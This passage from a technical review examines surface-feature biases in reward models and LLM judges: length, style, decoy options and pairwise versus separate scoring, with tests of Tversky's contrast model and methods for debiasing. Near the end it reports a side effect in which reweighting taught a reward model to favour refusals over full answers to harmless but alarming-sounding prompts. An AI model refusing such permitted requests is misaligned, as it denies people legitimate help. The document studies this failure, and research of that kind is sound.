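On WebGPT, the adaptive model was 63.2% accurate, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary model and 58–59% for two models that suppressed length on every prompt. With two other base models, the adaptive version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one but still more accurate than uniform suppression. Length therefore seems to carry some legitimate information that uniform suppression discards. The evidence that the network learned when length matters is weaker, because the adaptive version might have done better simply by keeping more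 of the preference for length.

The right length also depends on the user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. A reward model given only the current prompt has no information about earlier requests, so it has to apply something like an average preference.

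People's preference for the more verbose answer varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured it at 0.34 for MultiPref, 0.26 for PRISM and 0.16 for data from a general chatbot arena, on a scale where zero means no preference. The raters, prompts and responses all differed between the datasets, so the figures don't show which of these caused the variation.

Requests for a particular style test more directly whether reward models adjust to the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) used language models to write a separate prompt to suit each of four responses in different styles. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery got a prompt asking for the precise legal meaning, and a longer, chatty explanation got one about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt, so it would be right in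 about half of the comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right in 70.0% and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B in 64.7%. Both models evidently used the prompt, but they still often favoured a style that didn't suit it.

### How much of a reward ignores the prompt?

During preference training, a network can often lower its loss by learning which response looks better in general, without relying much on the prompt, because most pairs of responses appear in the data only once. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether a strong reward model had learned to do this. They took response pairs from two of the model's training datasets, replaced each prompt with random others from the same dataset, and measured the gap between the two responses' scores again. The new gaps were centred on the original ones.

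They then split each gap into a part that depends only on the two responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. Write Δ(x) for the gap under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − g) = ½.

Subtracting g, the average gap between the two responses across prompts, leaves the part of the gap that depends on the prompt, which averages zero. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, then g is 2 and the prompt-dependent parts are +1, 0 and −1. The same response wins under all three prompts because g is larger than any of the prompt-dependent parts. The full method gives a prompt more weight if the two responses are likely answers to it.

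A score gap that stays stable under random prompts isn't necessarily a mistake. If a prompt about tax law replaces one about baking, both baking answers are irrelevant, but the better-written one may still deserve the higher score. A second experiment by Mao and colleagues avoids this objection. They added a copy of each human preference pair, with the label reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. If the longer answer had originally won, the instruction was "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, the instruction was to make the response as long as possible.

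Every pair now appeared with both labels, so the network could gain nothing by ignoring the instruction. Yet the prompt-free part came to dominate the trained model's score gaps, and it was higher for the responses that people had originally rejected. The model averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. The network had only about a billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned to follow such a plain instruction.

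*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the questions in math problems and used reward models to pick the best of several solutions. Deleting the question barely reduced the quality of the chosen solutions, but substituting a different question reduced it more than any other change. The reward models' choices therefore depended on the question. A worked solution tends to restate the problem's numbers and conditions, so deleting the question may remove little information, whereas a wrong question contradicts the solution.

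Tests based on score gaps also miss any effect of a prompt that raises or lowers the scores of all its responses together. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this shared effect in six reward models. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in reward model scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Much of this variation between prompts came from the text of the responses, because scores still clustered by original prompt after the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

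However, reward models' average scores for each prompt agreed more with average human ratings when the models saw the real prompt. On an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, the correlation between the two averages was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. Reward models can thus use a prompt to judge the overall quality of its responses while making little use of it to choose between them.

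The shared effect matters when developers filter training data from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by score. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated responses, the selected responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by raw score.

### Adding another option

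In the attraction effect, adding a slightly worse option makes a better one more popular. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a design from consumer research that researchers have used to test language models for this effect. One group chooses between two comparable products. Another group also sees a decoy that is worse in every respect than one product but not the other. If the decoy has no influence, the relative popularity of the two original products should be the same in both groups.

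*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. Adding a decoy, a candidate clearly inferior to one of the others on every count, raised the share of choices for that better candidate. The effect was strongest when the decoy was strictly worse, but GPT-4 showed no sign of it in the first experiment on mechanical engineers.

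*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) had people and language models rate the credibility of search results about COVID-19, a task similar to what LLM judges do. Larger and newer models were better at telling sound information from misinformation. But they tended to rate a piece of misinformation higher when a more conspicuous piece appeared beside it, as did people.

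An added option can also take support away from a similar one. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested how Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options, matches customers' questions to labels. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the right label and its closest rival. When the new option resembled the rival, the odds moved towards the right label, the reverse of attraction.

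Vote splitting can cause this, because a paraphrase of the wrong label takes some of that label's support. In the experiment, adding such a paraphrase changed the top choice for 15% of all questions and for 31% of those where the original options were in close contention. Adding other options changed it for 5–6% of all questions and 14–16% of the close ones.

The results for Jev and the job candidates are compatible because a paraphrase is as good as the original, while a decoy is worse. Yearsley and colleagues found the same difference in people judging spirals. For LLM judges, this implies that two nearly identical good answers in one list could lower each other's chances, while a bad imitation of an answer could raise that answer's chances.

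Few tests have used chatbot responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to the same prompt, then replaced one and checked whether the other two changed places. When the replaced response came last in the list, the other two changed places in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When it came first, they did so in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. The replacement wasn't designed as a decoy, so the test shows that the alternatives matter but not in which direction. Without repeated runs on the same three responses, it's also unclear how many of the reversals were noise.

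Both models sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts even when they compared only two responses at a time. The larger model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of cases, and the smaller model did so in 10.8%.

### Separate scores or direct comparisons

In their main experiments, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the form of the question changes how much style influences an LLM judge. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two responses and chooses one or declares a tie. In absolute scoring, also called pointwise, it reads each response alone and scores it from 1 to 7. They used four open models as judges and ran every pairwise comparison in both orders to limit the effect of position.

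Researchers collected language-model judges' verdicts on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations covering subjects such as writing and science, then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more deferential style without changing the facts. The rewrites flipped about 35% of verdicts when judges compared the two answers directly and 9% when they scored each answer separately. Judge size made no consistent difference. Some of the flips may have been justified, since o3-mini writes much better than several of the older models whose answers it rewrote.

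A controlled test removed most of that doubt. Each of its 400 prompts contained three formatting instructions that a program could check. The judge had to consider only those instructions, so a tie was the right verdict when both answers followed all of them. The judge gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when it compared them directly.

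Scores that tie so often may be too coarse to distinguish close answers, which would also make their verdicts hard to overturn. But coarseness doesn't explain everything. When the researchers made an answer that broke one or two instructions sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy based on separate scores hardly changed. Two answers that follow the same instructions differ mainly in style, so a comparison may draw attention to style, much as diagnosticity would predict for people.

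Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the answers being judged. They compared judges' verdicts with human labels on two collections. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

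| Judge | Misleading answers, separate scores | Misleading answers, pairwise | Ordinary answers, separate scores | Ordinary answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On the misleading answers, the advantage of separate scores shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o. On ordinary answers, pairwise judging was better for all four judges, but a fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scores on both collections. Part of the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench may come from the scoring scale, because coarse scores produce ties where people had a preference.

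Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. Of these explanations, 64 correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge chose. If they reflect how the judge reached its verdicts, it detected the flaws but gave them too little weight.

Another experiment supports the idea that seeing both answers together causes errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed each misleading answer in writing and then chose between them. It chose correctly 37.6% of the time when it could see both answers while writing, and 54.2% of the time when it assessed each answer alone and compared them only at the end. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.2% either way, so the problem may matter less for strong judges.

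Context may still affect newer models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how cues about pleasure or practical use affected models' choices between premium and ordinary products. Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to the cues, and step-by-step reasoning made two of the Qwen models more sensitive. But these were shopping decisions, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to grading answers.

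Comparisons still have advantages over separate scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that the second response gives the judge a point of reference, which tends to bring its verdicts closer to people's. It also cites evidence that separate scores are easier to manipulate with adversarial responses. That seems to conflict with the results on LLMBar, but comparisons may protect a judge against some kinds of misleading answers and not others.

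Scoring responses separately takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores but 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. A sorting procedure could use fewer comparisons, but it assumes that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C.

The form of the question affects people too. *Peering Through Preferences* found that ratings and rankings implied different preferences in 60% of cases, for both human and AI annotators. That figure probably includes cases in which one method gave a tie and the other didn't, since two unrelated choices between two options would disagree only half the time. Human annotators gave denser answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly. Comparison therefore seems to have reduced the influence of a surface feature on people, whereas it increased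 that influence on Tripathi and colleagues' LLM judges.

These effects can reach a reward model through its training labels, even though it scores every response alone. If an LLM judge picks the more assertive of two equally good answers because it saw them side by side, the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score assertive answers higher, even when there is no other answer to compare. *Peering Through Preferences* found a related effect in language models. Those trained on rankings beat those trained on ratings when evaluators compared responses, but not when evaluators rated them.

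## Do theories of human salience predict what trained systems do?

Tversky's contrast model adds up the features that two objects share and subtracts those that only one of them has, with weights that depend on the task and on the other objects present. Reward models and safety classifiers don't explicitly judge similarity, so the theory needs an extra assumption before it predicts anything about them. The most natural case is an LLM judge that receives a reference answer, written in advance, and rates how close each response comes to it. If A is the set of features of the response and R the set of features of the reference, the rating should be

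S(a, r) = θf(A∩R) − αf(A−R) − βf(R−A).

The second term penalises anything the response adds to the reference, and the third penalises anything it omits. For a safety classifier, the reference could be a typical harmful request.

### Four predictions

| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that all the options share loses weight | The reference and a response both contain a list. The judge rates the response among others with lists, then among others without | The rating is no higher in the second set |
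| A feature that splits the options into groups gains weight | Two responses stay the same while a third changes, so that it groups with one or the other. The judge ranks all three | The order of the first two doesn't change, or it changes in favour of the one that the third resembles |
| A more intense feature counts for more | The same alarming word appears in ordinary type, then in capitals | The verdict doesn't change, or the word counts for less |
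| Swapping the two items changes the judgement | The judge rates how similar the response is to the reference, then how similar the reference is to the response | The ratings match even when one text has far more salient features of its own |

The first test uses ratings because choices can't reveal the effect. A feature shared by all the responses adds the same amount to every score, whatever its weight, so it cancels out when the responses are compared.

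The fourth prediction would matter in practice. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, a response with extra material of salience 3 loses 2.4 points, while one that omits material of salience 3 loses 0.6. Reversing the question, so that it compares the reference to the response, swaps the two penalties. Rewording the question could therefore make a judge that followed the contrast model penalize omissions more than padding, instead of the reverse.

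No published work appears to have tested the contrast model on a reward model, a safety classifier or an LLM judge. Ordinary reward models and classifiers would fail the first two tests because they read one text at a time. They could pass the third, but so could any system that adds up evidence. Granite, for example, raised more false alarms on prompts with more trigger words, and a simple word counter would do the same.

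Some experiments on LLM judges come close to the other predictions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that judges comparing two responses are prone to position bias. However, always leaning towards the first response is a fixed bias, whereas the contrast model predicts a shift that depends on which text has more salient features of its own, and no shift if the two are equal. Tripathi and colleagues found that style influenced judges more in direct comparisons, which fits diagnosticity, but they changed the form of the question as well as what the judge could see, so there could be other explanations.

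*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable design for testing the second prediction. In the study, 207 people chose which of several foods was most similar to a target food. In one question, the options were a kiwi, a raspberry and a third fruit. The kiwi was chosen more often when the third fruit was a strawberry, and the raspberry more often when it was a pear, as in Tversky's experiments with faces. A second survey used randomly picked foods, offering four options and then the same options with each one removed in turn. In both surveys, the changes due to context were about 13–14% as large as the typical spread in similarity scores, so the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen examples.

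Vote splitting could still explain these results, since people who go by colour would divide their votes between two red fruits. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether their participants formed a single population by measuring how surprising each person's answers were overall. But if half of the participants went by colour and half by type of fruit, and each group's favourite got half of the votes, everyone's answers would be equally surprising and the test would not detect the two groups. The same problem would affect a judge's probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines an index of how much an added option changes the odds between two others, but vote splitting changes those odds too. Full rankings would be a better test.

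### Order effects in similarity ratings

Researchers have run more direct tests on language models that aren't acting as judges. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated Tversky and Gati's experiment with 21 pairs of countries and a 20-point scale. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and several Llama models, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and with three wordings of the question, for a total of 96 combinations.

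Uprety and colleagues counted a combination as human-like if it met two conditions. The model had to rate the countries as significantly more similar when the less prominent one came first, as people did. It also had to show no significant difference when one prompt contained both orders, because they assumed that a person who saw both questions together would give the same answer twice. They report nine human-like combinations in the text but list only eight in the table.

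This is weak evidence for a human-like order effect. At the 5% significance level, about five of 96 tests would meet the first condition by chance. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, and a simple correction for 96 tests would require one below about 0.0005. Three of the eight combinations used the wording "how similar are A and B", which treats neither item as the subject or reference point, so the contrast model predicts no asymmetry for them.

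GPT-4 matched the original study most closely. With Tversky and Gati's wording and a temperature of 0.5, it showed the order effect and gave the two orders identical ratings when they appeared together, but the table lists no other temperature at which it did so. The experiment also can't rule out a small effect, because people's ratings differed by only 0.42 points on average and 21 pairs may be too few to detect a difference of that size in a model.

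Researchers often compare texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. The usual measure, cosine similarity, can't show an order effect because it gives the same result in both directions. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) instead used the language model BERT to estimate how likely one word is given another, which can differ by direction. These differences correlated with the asymmetries in human word associations. But association isn't the same as similarity, since "stork" may bring "baby" to mind more often than the reverse even though the two aren't much alike.

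### Agreement with people's choices

Language models can match human similarity judgements well when the context stays the same. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, on 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The study compared the words' embeddings at each layer and also asked the instruction-tuned models to make the same choice.

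On average, an individual person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The embeddings of several models matched this figure at their best layer, and even small models came close. When models answered directly, agreement depended much more on model size. Llama-3.2-1B agreed with the majority in 80% of cases by its embeddings but only 48% by its answers, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 82% by both. The embedding figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same words they reported results on.

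The models' embeddings also failed to reflect some of what people found relevant. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but the embeddings of all the models without instruction training favoured "rat". The embeddings were also a weak guide to where people disagreed, as the correlation between human agreement and how clearly a model favoured one word was below 0.4. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 also predicted people's choices very well when the words were randomly selected, and better than when they were closely related.

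None of this tests Tversky's claim about context, since a system with fixed weights could agree with people on every set of words. Giallanza and Campbell (2024) varied the context in *Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In two simulations, leading language models reasoned differently about the same item depending on the task and on what appeared around it, as people do. One version of the abstract reports that embeddings lacked this sensitivity and another that they had less of it, so it is safer to say only that they were less sensitive.

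The difference is understandable, because the embedding of a single word contains no information about the other words in the task, whereas a model answering a question reads the whole prompt. A reward model also reads each response separately, so even if a language model gives human-like answers in a similarity task, a reward model built from it may not react to context in the same way.

### Does context change the weights or only the choice?

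A choice can shift in a human-like way for reasons other than the theory's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* tests this with a more recent account of salience from economics, in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making and then adjust how much price and quality matter. A shopper who thinks of jam as a treat pays more attention to quality, and one who thinks of it as a staple pays more attention to price. With weights α_Q for quality and α_P for price, the shopper buys the premium jar when

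α_Q × (difference in quality) > α_P × (difference in price).

The experiment gave 12 models about 140,000 such choices. Some prompts included a cue that suggests a treat, such as having just earned a small reward, and others included a cue that suggests an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often with the treat cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Judged only by their choices, the models behaved as the theory predicts.

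The researchers then estimated the weights by varying price and quality separately, using the ten of the 12 models whose internal scores for the two options were available. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, 62% showed one, and 12% showed the opposite of both. If the direction of each change had been random and independent, 25% would have shown both. Overall, 57% of the individual changes in sensitivity to price or quality went in the predicted direction.

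So the cues changed the models' choices but didn't reliably shift the weights they gave to price and quality as the theory predicts. All of the models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so they weren't choosing at random. Doubling the premium product's relative quality raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points, and doubling its relative price lowered that share by 15 points. Larger differences had larger effects, as intensity would predict, but any sensible buyer would respond this way.

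The first step of the theory predicted the models' choices better than the second. The cues had most influence on products that weren't clearly treats or staples, which makes sense if the models first classified the purchase. Earlier examples in the prompt also affected the choice. With eight shopping problems placed before the real one, the premium product's share rose from 49% when all eight had ordinary cues to 74% when all eight had treat cues. This could matter for LLM judges that grade many answers in one prompt.

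The comparison with people is indirect, because the experiment included no human participants and its predictions came from earlier studies with different materials. Still, the experiment shows why a match between human and model choices is weak support for a theory of salience. An LLM judge might favour the same answer as people in every context while weighing length and accuracy quite differently.

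### Vision models and the context of a comparison

A dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart can be grouped by animal or by vehicle. When people saw pictures of all three, with a deer as context, they picked the canoe as the odd one out. A vision model with fixed embeddings picked the dog. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would match people better if the context could change the weights.

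Their data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues grouped those two with one of the pictures that had not been chosen, which became the odd one out, and used the central picture as the context. They compared three versions of each vision model:

1. The original model, which measures similarity directly from its embeddings.
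2. A version that transforms all embeddings in the same way, after training on about a million of these human judgements.
3. A version that also uses the context picture to compute a new set of weights for each comparison.

The table shows the percentage of new cases in which each version found the odd one out. Guessing would give 33%. The "human-aligned" models had already been trained on human similarity judgements.

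| Vision model | Original | Fixed transformation | Weights depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context helped every model by 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. But the test's design gives context an advantage. The odd one out is always a picture that the participant had not chosen as similar to the central one, so a model could do well by picking the picture least similar to the context. That rule uses the context without changing the weight of any feature. The experiment didn't include this rule as a comparison, and the third version could have learned something close to it.

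Even if the third version does reweight features, the researchers had to add that ability and train it on human choices, which is evidence that the original models lacked it. Born and colleagues also note that their method can reweight any direction in the embedding, whereas people can shift attention only between certain established dimensions, such as size or colour.

Context can also affect a model through the human judgements used to train it. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected similarity judgements of medical images and household objects in different contexts and trained vision models on them. The models' performance differed widely between contexts, though the conference abstract doesn't give figures. A reward model could have the same problem if the people or LLM judges who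 labelled its preference data saw the responses alongside different alternatives.

A study from the same research group comes closest to testing diagnosticity. Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, had people and versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pick the odd one out of three images of tissue. The three images showed the same disease, different diseases in the same tissue, or different tissues and diseases. Tversky's theory predicts that tissue type should not affect choices in the first two conditions, where all three images share it, but should become important in the third. The abstract doesn't report how the models compared with people.

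### A network layer based on the contrast model

*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) builds the contrast model into a network. An ordinary final layer stores a prototype for each possible output, such as a bird species, and compares the input with it by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results (a dot product). The paper's layer compares sets of features instead. It learns a list of feature vectors, and an input has a feature if its dot product with that vector is positive. The size of the dot product is the feature's strength. The layer also learns the prototypes and the weights θ, α and β.

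Suppose there are three features, with these strengths:

| Feature | Input | Prototype | How the layer treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Shared |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | Only the input has it |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | Only the prototype has it |

One option is to count a shared feature at the smaller of its two strengths, which is 1 here. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the input to the prototype is 1 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, and the similarity of the prototype to the input is 1 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.6. A dot product would be the same in both directions.

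The layer improved results in some tests but not others. According to Doumbouya and colleagues' 2026 poster, it raised a standard image classifier's accuracy on bird species from 62.8% to 65.2% but made no real difference on handwritten digits, where accuracy was already 99.5%. In a version of GPT-2 trained from scratch on a small collection of text, it cut the number of parameters from 124 million to 81 million and lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 113 to 104. In one comparison in the 2025 version that started from GPT-2's released weights, the ordinary layer did slightly better, with a perplexity of 20.0 against 20.5.

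These results show that the contrast model can be useful in engineering, but not that ordinary networks, which lack this layer, follow it. The improvement may also have little to do with psychology, because the new layer can compute functions that a single ordinary layer can't, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A different nonlinear layer might have helped as much.

One result that wasn't built in does fit Tversky's theory. The trained networks had α larger than β, so they gave more weight to the input's own features than to the prototype's, as Tversky assumed people do with the subject of a comparison. But Doumbouya and colleagues trained the layer to classify images and predict words, and their main experiments didn't compare its similarities with human judgements. The layer also leaves out diagnosticity, because a feature's strength depends only on the object and the learned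 feature vector, and adding another option to the comparison doesn't change it.

### Salience during judgement, availability during training

In Tversky's theory, salience is the weight people give a feature while judging, so it can change with each new set of options. Availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature, affects which features the network learns to use, and its parameters stay fixed after training. Researchers need different experiments to detect the two effects. If changing only the other options gives a feature more influence on a trained judge's verdicts, the cause must arise during judgement. If making a feature easier to extract and retraining the network changes its verdicts on the same test items, the cause lies in training.

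The two ideas have similar parts. Intensity resembles availability, since a large shape in a picture both catches the eye and is easy for a network to extract. Diagnosticity resembles predictivity, but it doesn't need labels. For example, if five of ten answers use bold type, it divides them into two equal groups and is highly diagnostic. But if bold answers won half of the training pairs, bold type has no predictivity, and giving it weight wouldn't help the network predict the winner.

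Theories of human salience and the way reward models are trained can also lead to opposite expectations. Suppose both answers in every training pair are polite. These pairs provide little training signal for how to weight politeness. If the reward model later scores a mixture of polite and rude answers, Tversky's theory suggests that politeness should become more important, because it now distinguishes the options. But the model will apply whatever weight it had at the end of training.

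So far, availability has predicted the behavior of trained systems better than salience has. When Hermann and colleagues directly changed a feature's availability, networks' reliance on that feature shifted in the expected direction. Lovering and colleagues' measure of availability predicted how many counterexamples pretrained language models needed. In the tests of salience, by contrast, language models showed a doubtful order effect, and changes in weight matched the theory about as often as expected by chance. Diagnosticity is also an uncertain basis for predictions about machines, because the effect largely disappeared in people when Evers and Lakens asked them for rankings.

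The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the evidence for availability comes from artificial tasks or small models, and Paren found that enough data could make networks prefer the more predictive feature anyway. No experiment has tested both ideas on the same evaluator. Availability and salience also explain different results. The availability of style during training can't by itself explain why style swayed Tripathi and colleagues' judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored them separately. Training may have made the judges respond differently to the two formats, but style's influence changed during judging. Salience can't explain why balancing the training data by length removed the length preference of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model, which scored every answer alone both before and after.

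## How can reliance on a surface feature be reduced?

Balancing the WebGPT data by length required discarding pairs, and the retrained reward model was barely better than chance. Researchers have since looked for ways to remove a model's preference for a surface feature while keeping what it learns about quality from the pairs. They can change the training data and retrain, edit the model's activations while it scores a response, or correct its scores afterwards.

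### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs behind the four reward models they had tested. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. To counter such imbalances, they used counterfactual data augmentation, which creates new pairs in which the feature loses:

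1. They label both responses in each training pair for the feature, say jargon.
2. Where neither response has it, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add it.
3. The original chosen response and the rewritten rejected one form a new pair.
4. They mix these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and train the reward model further on the mixture.

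If the rejected answer about exercise was thin but plainly worded, the new training pair keeps the chosen answer and replaces the rejected one with a thin answer that uses jargon such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". A reward model that gives a bonus for jargon has a higher loss on this pair than one that doesn't.

Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, averaged over the five features, and the average score on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

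Both failures follow from the design. The reward models hadn't overvalued structure or sycophancy, but the new training pairs show the feature only in the rejected response, so training on them lowers the feature's score regardless of where it started. The rejected response is also the only one that GPT-4o processed, so a network could lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's wording. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in every test pair.

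### Reweighting the existing pairs

Patterning adds no pairs. It gives each existing pair its own weight in the loss, based on an estimate of how that pair affects performance on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, with RM-Bench as the benchmark:

1. They train a reward model on the 74,508 pairs as they are.
2. Starting from the trained network, they take small training steps with random noise added, and collect 400 slightly different versions that should still fit the training data well.
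3. They compare each version's loss on the training pairs with its loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard groups.
4. They choose a target, which is a desired change in the three benchmark losses, and calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it.
5. They retrain on the reweighted pairs.

The third step depends on a quantity called susceptibility. For a benchmark loss φ and a training pair j, it is

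χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L),

where ℓ_j is the loss on that pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the different versions. Suppose the versions that do unusually well on one training pair also tend to do well on Hard pairs. The covariance is then positive and χ_j is negative, which means that more weight on this pair should lower the Hard loss.

The OffsetBias training pairs were built to counter style bias. For chat prompts, they have an average susceptibility of +0.026 for the Easy loss and −0.074 for the Hard loss, so giving them more weight should hurt performance on Easy pairs and improve it on Hard ones. Pairs from Magpie Ultra, another source, help on both but more on Easy (−0.012 against −0.005), and patterning reduces their weight. The drawback is that the reward model probably also learns something about quality from these pairs, which compare a trained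 assistant's answer with the often garbled output of a model without such training.

The main target was +2 for the Easy loss, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. It deliberately makes the model worse at Easy pairs because the model gets some of them right only through its style preference. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for the more elaborate answer. On an Easy pair, the right answer is more elaborate, so it wins by 0.7 even if the model scores the wrong answer 0.3 points higher on content. Without the bonus, the model would get this pair wrong. On a Hard pair, the wrong answer is more elaborate, so the right answer loses by 0.7 even if the model scores it 0.3 points higher on content. Without the bonus, the right answer would win. Removing a style preference should therefore bring Easy and Hard accuracy closer to accuracy on Normal pairs, where style is matched.

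The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first three rows are averages over five training runs, and the last comes from a single run.

| Reweighting | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target, three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Main target, with one class of refusal pairs reset to normal weight | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Finer target, fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
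| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

With the main target, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17 while Normal accuracy barely moved, which is roughly what removing a style bonus should do. But the effect was very uneven. For chat prompts, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal (65.5% and 65.9%), while for code neither changed by more than half a point. The lost Easy accuracy can also matter in practice, because if the better answer in a developer's own data is usually the more elaborate one, the debiased model will pick it less often.

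### Tracing a side effect to its training pairs

Some of the fall on Easy pairs was unintended. RM-Bench includes prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer fully and the wrong one is to refuse. On these prompts, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Normal accuracy also fell, by 16.8 points, which the loss of a style bonus can't explain.

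Wang and colleagues were suspicious of training pairs in which a long answer was chosen over a short refusal. They searched the rejected responses for phrases typical of refusals and found 2,112 pairs in which the chosen response was also more than twice as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter had negative weights. The method reverses the label when a weight is negative, so the retrained model learned from over 500 pairs in which the refusal was now labeled as better than the answer.

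Length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in weight, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the part of WildGuard that contains harmless requests phrased to look suspicious.

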